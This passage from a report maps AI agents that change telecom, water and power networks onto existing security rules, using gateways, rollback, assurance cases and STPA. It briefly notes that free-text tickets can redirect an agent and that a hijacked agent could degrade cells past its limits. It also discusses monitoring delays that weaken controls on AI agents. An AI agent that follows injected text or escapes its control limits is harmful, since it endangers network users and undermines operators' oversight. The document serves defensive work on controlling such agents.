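| Control | The agent's own key, a 15-minute token tied to a ticket, and a policy check on each request | The agent's own key, and permission to run listed pumps at 40% to 80% of full speed |
| Evidence | The gateway refuses a 6-degree tilt, a sixth cell and a copied token | The gateway refuses a speed of 90% and an unlisted pump |
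| Uncovered | Permitted changes for the wrong purpose | Permitted speeds that are unsafe in combination |

The telecom clause on credentials applies to each "user or system", so it covers an agent as written. The clause on necessary access uses the word "person", which in UK law can include a company but not a program. A literal reading would therefore limit the engineers' access but not the agent's, while a reading based on the clause's purpose would limit both.

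The token also fits the UK Government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), under which providers should authorise and monitor every administrative access, limit its duration, and link it to a specific purpose or ticket.

The draft also says that automation is likely to be a security critical function. The UK Government's consultation response, *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026), reports that some companies feared this would wrongly include minor tools. The government kept automation among its examples. If the agent is a security critical function, an engineer who edits its prompt is manually changing that function. The two-person rule and the duty to raise an immediate alert would then apply to the prompt as well as to the network.

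The water company needs another control for its uncovered risk. Suppose three pumps feed a main that is safe only while their speeds add up to no more than 200%. Each pump is allowed to run at 80%, but all three at that speed would total 240%. The gateway therefore has to check the combined speed as well as each request.

### Mapping rollback

The second table compares the same telecom regulations with CIP-009, the recovery standard for the North American power grid. Its example is a hypothetical power company that uses an agent to change settings on substation controllers.

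| Step | UK telecom regulations | NERC CIP-009 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep copies of the information needed to run the network, and have procedures for replacing damaged information from them | Have recovery plans for the more important systems and test them |
| Purpose | Limit the harm from a security compromise and recover from it | Restore the functions that keep the grid reliable |
| Control | A saved configuration before each change, and a router that restores it unless a confirmation arrives | A saved copy of each controller's settings, and a procedure for reloading it |
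| Evidence | The old route returns within ten minutes even with engineers locked out; staff restore a router from an offline copy | Staff reload a spare controller within a set time |
| Uncovered | Emergency calls that failed before the rollback | Equipment that the wrong setting has already damaged |

The telecom recovery duties also cover an agent's accidental errors, which can count as security compromises under the UK Government's 2021 Act. The regulations require providers to replace their backup copies with "reasonable frequency". For the invented operator, a nightly copy could be 200 changes out of date, so the operator needs the copy that its gateway saves before each change. It also still needs offline copies, because the regulations define these as copies that signals on the network can't reach.

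Providers must also be able to deal with a compromise without risking another. After AT&T's 2024 rollback, phones trying to reconnect overloaded its systems, so the operator's evidence should include a test of how many phones can reconnect at once.

For the power company, the difficulty is deciding when to start recovery. A controller with the wrong trip voltage is still running, so staff may not realize it needs recovery. CIP-009 requires the company to specify the conditions that activate its recovery plan, and the company should list a harmful change by an agent as one of them.

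### Compensating controls

A compensating control is a measure accepted in place of one that a rule names but an operator can't apply. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), the revised edition issued on 14 July, still lets providers depart from its measures. They must explain why if Ofcom asks and has reasonable grounds to suspect that they aren't following the code. Departing from the code doesn't exempt them from the regulations.

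Suppose an operator has an agent that only reads network settings. The UK Government's draft warns that someone with read-only access to equipment may easily gain the ability to change it. It therefore calls for separate tools to extract the data and store it away from the management network. If an old router can't export its settings that way, the operator could put a gateway in front of it that passes only five fixed read commands.

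To justify the gateway, the operator has to show that it serves the same purpose as the control it replaces, and does so at least as well. Engineers can send write commands through the agent's account and check that none reach the router. The exception also needs a named owner and an end date, such as the day the router is due for replacement, or it may stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

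### The argument that existing rules are enough

If mapping works this well, an operator might need nothing more. The argument for that has three premises:

1. An agent is an IT system.
2. Sector rules already govern IT systems able to do the same damage.
3. The controls in those rules keep their effect when the user is an agent.

It follows that mapping an agent to the existing rules is enough.

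The Five Eyes agencies hold the first premise. ASD's ACSC calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and it advises organisations to manage them within existing cyber security frameworks. This helps because the operator's security team already knows those frameworks, and many of the weaknesses agents have exploited, such as exposed passwords, are old ones.

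British regulators take a similar approach. Ofcom describes its regulation as generally technology-neutral, so companies are largely free to deploy AI without its permission. In a letter quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Asks UK Telecoms Providers to Asses Security Risks of Frontier AI* (2026), Ofcom asks providers to address the security risks of frontier AI with measures in line with the existing telecom code. In a parallel letter, it refers operators of essential services to the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's general security framework. Both letters concern frontier models in general, so they don't settle whether the same measures are enough for an agent that can change a network.

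Whether the second premise holds depends on the country and the action. US carriers have few federal rules on network changes to which they can map a baseline. In the power sector, CIP-010 may not cover a change to trip voltage.

The third premise is the weakest, and the agencies doubt it. ASD's ACSC says that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. NIST is building its agent overlays from its existing catalogue of controls, which supports the first premise. But it is tailoring those controls separately for single agents and groups of agents, which it would have little reason to do if they already fitted both.

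### Five differences that test the argument

Under the UK Government's draft, providers should seek a "reproducible" way of operating their networks, but an agent can respond differently to identical inputs. An operator can still apply that word to the commands its gateway records, which engineers can replay exactly. This covers the network's configuration but not how often the agent makes a bad choice. For that, the operator needs a new requirement that sets a maximum failure rate and enough test runs to show the agent meets it.

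The UK Government's regulations require providers to shield workstations from outside signals if those workstations can make significant changes to critical functions. The draft code also warns against "browse-up" administration, in which staff manage a network from a less trusted computer, such as the one they use for email. An agent that reads free-text tickets and changes routes has much the same weakness, because ordinary text can redirect it.

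The operator can therefore treat untrusted text like an outside signal and pass the agent only a cell number, a time and a fault code from a fixed list. The agent would lose useful details, and a false fault code could still mislead it. Reinterpreting the clause helps, but the operator also needs a compensating control, such as requiring an independent alarm before any change.

A supplier can change the model behind an AI agent. UK telecom providers must already have contracts that require suppliers to disclose security risks and let the provider monitor supplier activity on its network. The hypothetical operator can read these clauses as covering model changes and require advance notice in the contract, so no new rule is needed.

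The patching rule is harder to reconcile with retesting. If a new model version fixes a security weakness, it may count as a patch. A provider that wants more than 14 days to install a patch must get a written decision from an appropriate level of management. Repeating the first three stages of release would take about six months. The operator could justify that delay in writing, but would need a compensating control in the meantime, such as withdrawing the agent's permission to change routes.

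Agents can act faster than people can review their work. The two-person rule sets no minimum time for a review, so two engineers who approve a route in 16 seconds may satisfy its wording. The draft code lists nine considerations for automation, including trusted data, least privilege and ease of rollback, but no limit on the number of changes. It mentions an alarm for when an automated process stops, but no way to stop one. The operator needs a new requirement that limits how many cells an agent can affect before someone or something stops it.

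Finally, responsibility can spread along a chain of agents. UK law partly addresses this, since providers remain responsible for the security of their networks when they use suppliers. The draft code also says every automated process should have a named business and operational owner, but naming an owner doesn't help that person find out which agent caused an outage.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can require them all to record each delegation. Where several organisations share rules, they have to agree on the record. In open environments, no central authority can require such a record. The hypothetical operator therefore needs to add a shared record to its contract requirements before it connects its agent to a supplier's. It should also keep agents that can change the network out of open environments.

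The third premise holds best for controls that work regardless of who sends a request, such as a gateway or a backup, and is much weaker for controls that depend on a user being consistent, slow enough to supervise and personally answerable. Mapping to existing rules is therefore a good way to start a baseline, but the operator must also set limits on failure rates and exposure, which those rules may lack.

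### A checklist and an assurance case

A checklist records whether each control exists or passed its test. An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

The hypothetical operator might claim that a hijacked agent can't worsen service on more than five cells before someone stops it. This depends on three smaller claims: the gateway is the only route to the antennas, it blocks changes to a sixth cell under any ticket, and the agent can't give itself permission by opening a ticket. The operator has a test for each claim.

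A reviewer could accept all three and still reject the main claim, because with ten tickets open the agent could change 50 cells. A checklist would still show "limit on changes" as ticked, but in the assurance case the operator has to raise the figure in its claim to 50 or add a limit across all tickets.

A team eager to launch can write a persuasive assurance case by leaving out awkward evidence, so someone outside the team should look for ways the main claim could be false even if every test passes. Checklists are quicker and easier to compare, so they are still useful for simple facts, such as whether every agent has its own credential.

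### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

An assurance case can address only the dangers its writers have thought of. ASD's ACSC recommends using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for others. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which controllers, which may be people or software, send commands to a process and receive feedback from it. Analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out how each could come about.

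Suppose the invented agent can move the traffic of a hundred cells to another link. The loss to prevent is failed emergency calls, and the hazard is a link with more traffic than it can carry. STPA considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe:

- The agent doesn't move the traffic when the current link fails.
- It moves the traffic to a link without enough spare capacity.
- It moves the traffic too late, or sends the commands in the wrong order.
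- It stops partway, or leaves the traffic on the backup link for too long.

In one example, a network link can carry 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), and traffic reports arrive every 15 minutes. The 03:00 report shows a load of 4 Gbps. At 03:05, an engineer moves another 3 Gbps onto the link. At 03:10, the agent proposes adding 5 Gbps. It calculates a total of 9 Gbps from the 03:00 report, and the engineer who approves the change sees the same report. The actual total is 12 Gbps, so the link is overloaded.

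The danger in this example comes from two decisions that looked correct but were based on old feedback. The report arrived on time, the gateway applied its policy, and the router carried out its commands, so an analysis limited to component failures could miss the problem. To prevent it, the gateway should read the link's current load just before each change and reserve capacity for changes already under way. The operator can then add this control to its baseline and test it by repeating the sequence.

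Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a generic AI company. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. In AI companies' published frameworks, they found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. A telecom operator should check its own procedures for the same gap.

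The study by Carlucci and colleagues is a demonstration based mostly on public documents, so it doesn't show that STPA prevents outages. They also note that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards, so the operator could have two teams analyse the same agent separately and compare their lists. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend a security version, STPA-Sec, which in this example might lead analysts to ask whether an attacker could delay the traffic report. The agencies recommend a related method, CAST, for incidents that have already happened.

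### TM Forum's work on proof

TM Forum's October 2026 certification is meant to make this kind of evidence standard across the telecom industry. According to TelecomTV, it sets trust levels for AI systems and covers policy, people, process and platform controls. TM Forum developed it with the consultancy Accenture and had support from ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding operators.

Guy Lupo, who leads the work, argues that operators must be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions, not just keep logs. He wants them to show which agent acted, what it changed, whether it had permission, what instructions it received and why it made its decision. The invented operator's gateway can show the first three. Why the agent made its decision is much harder to prove, even by rerunning the agent on its saved inputs.

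At TM Forum's hackathon the same month, the winning team also tracked spending and performance drift, and other teams used infrastructure audit data to detect suspicious activity. The certification is too new for anyone to know whether certified operators have fewer outages, so an operator should use it as evidence in its assurance case, not as a substitute for one.

### Does the minimum become the maximum?

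Critics often object that a minimum list becomes the most anyone does. An operator that meets every item can tell its board and its regulator that it complies, and engineers who want another control then have to justify the extra cost. The UK consultation offers some evidence for this. According to the UK Government, some of the 30 responses said that Ofcom's monitoring pushed providers towards a "checklist" approach. These companies have an interest in lighter monitoring, but the government did not refute their claim. It replied that Ofcom also needs the information for its annual reports on how far providers follow the code.

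The best argument for a list of minimum controls is that many operators would do less without one. In TM Forum and IBM's survey, few operators could support their trust in their AI with evidence. Vague requirements also cause problems. Some respondents to the UK consultation complained that a single broad measure on automation was not detailed enough to monitor or ensure compliance with the guidance behind it.

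The objection is therefore a good reason to supplement the list rather than abandon it. The UK Government's regulations already include two duties that are hard to meet by just ticking a box. Providers must assess their overall security risk in writing every year, and must run tests that imitate an attacker without telling the staff who respond how the tests will be carried out. The invented operator could similarly have an outsider attack its agent every quarter in a way the baseline doesn't mention. If the attack succeeds, the operator adds the missing control to the baseline.
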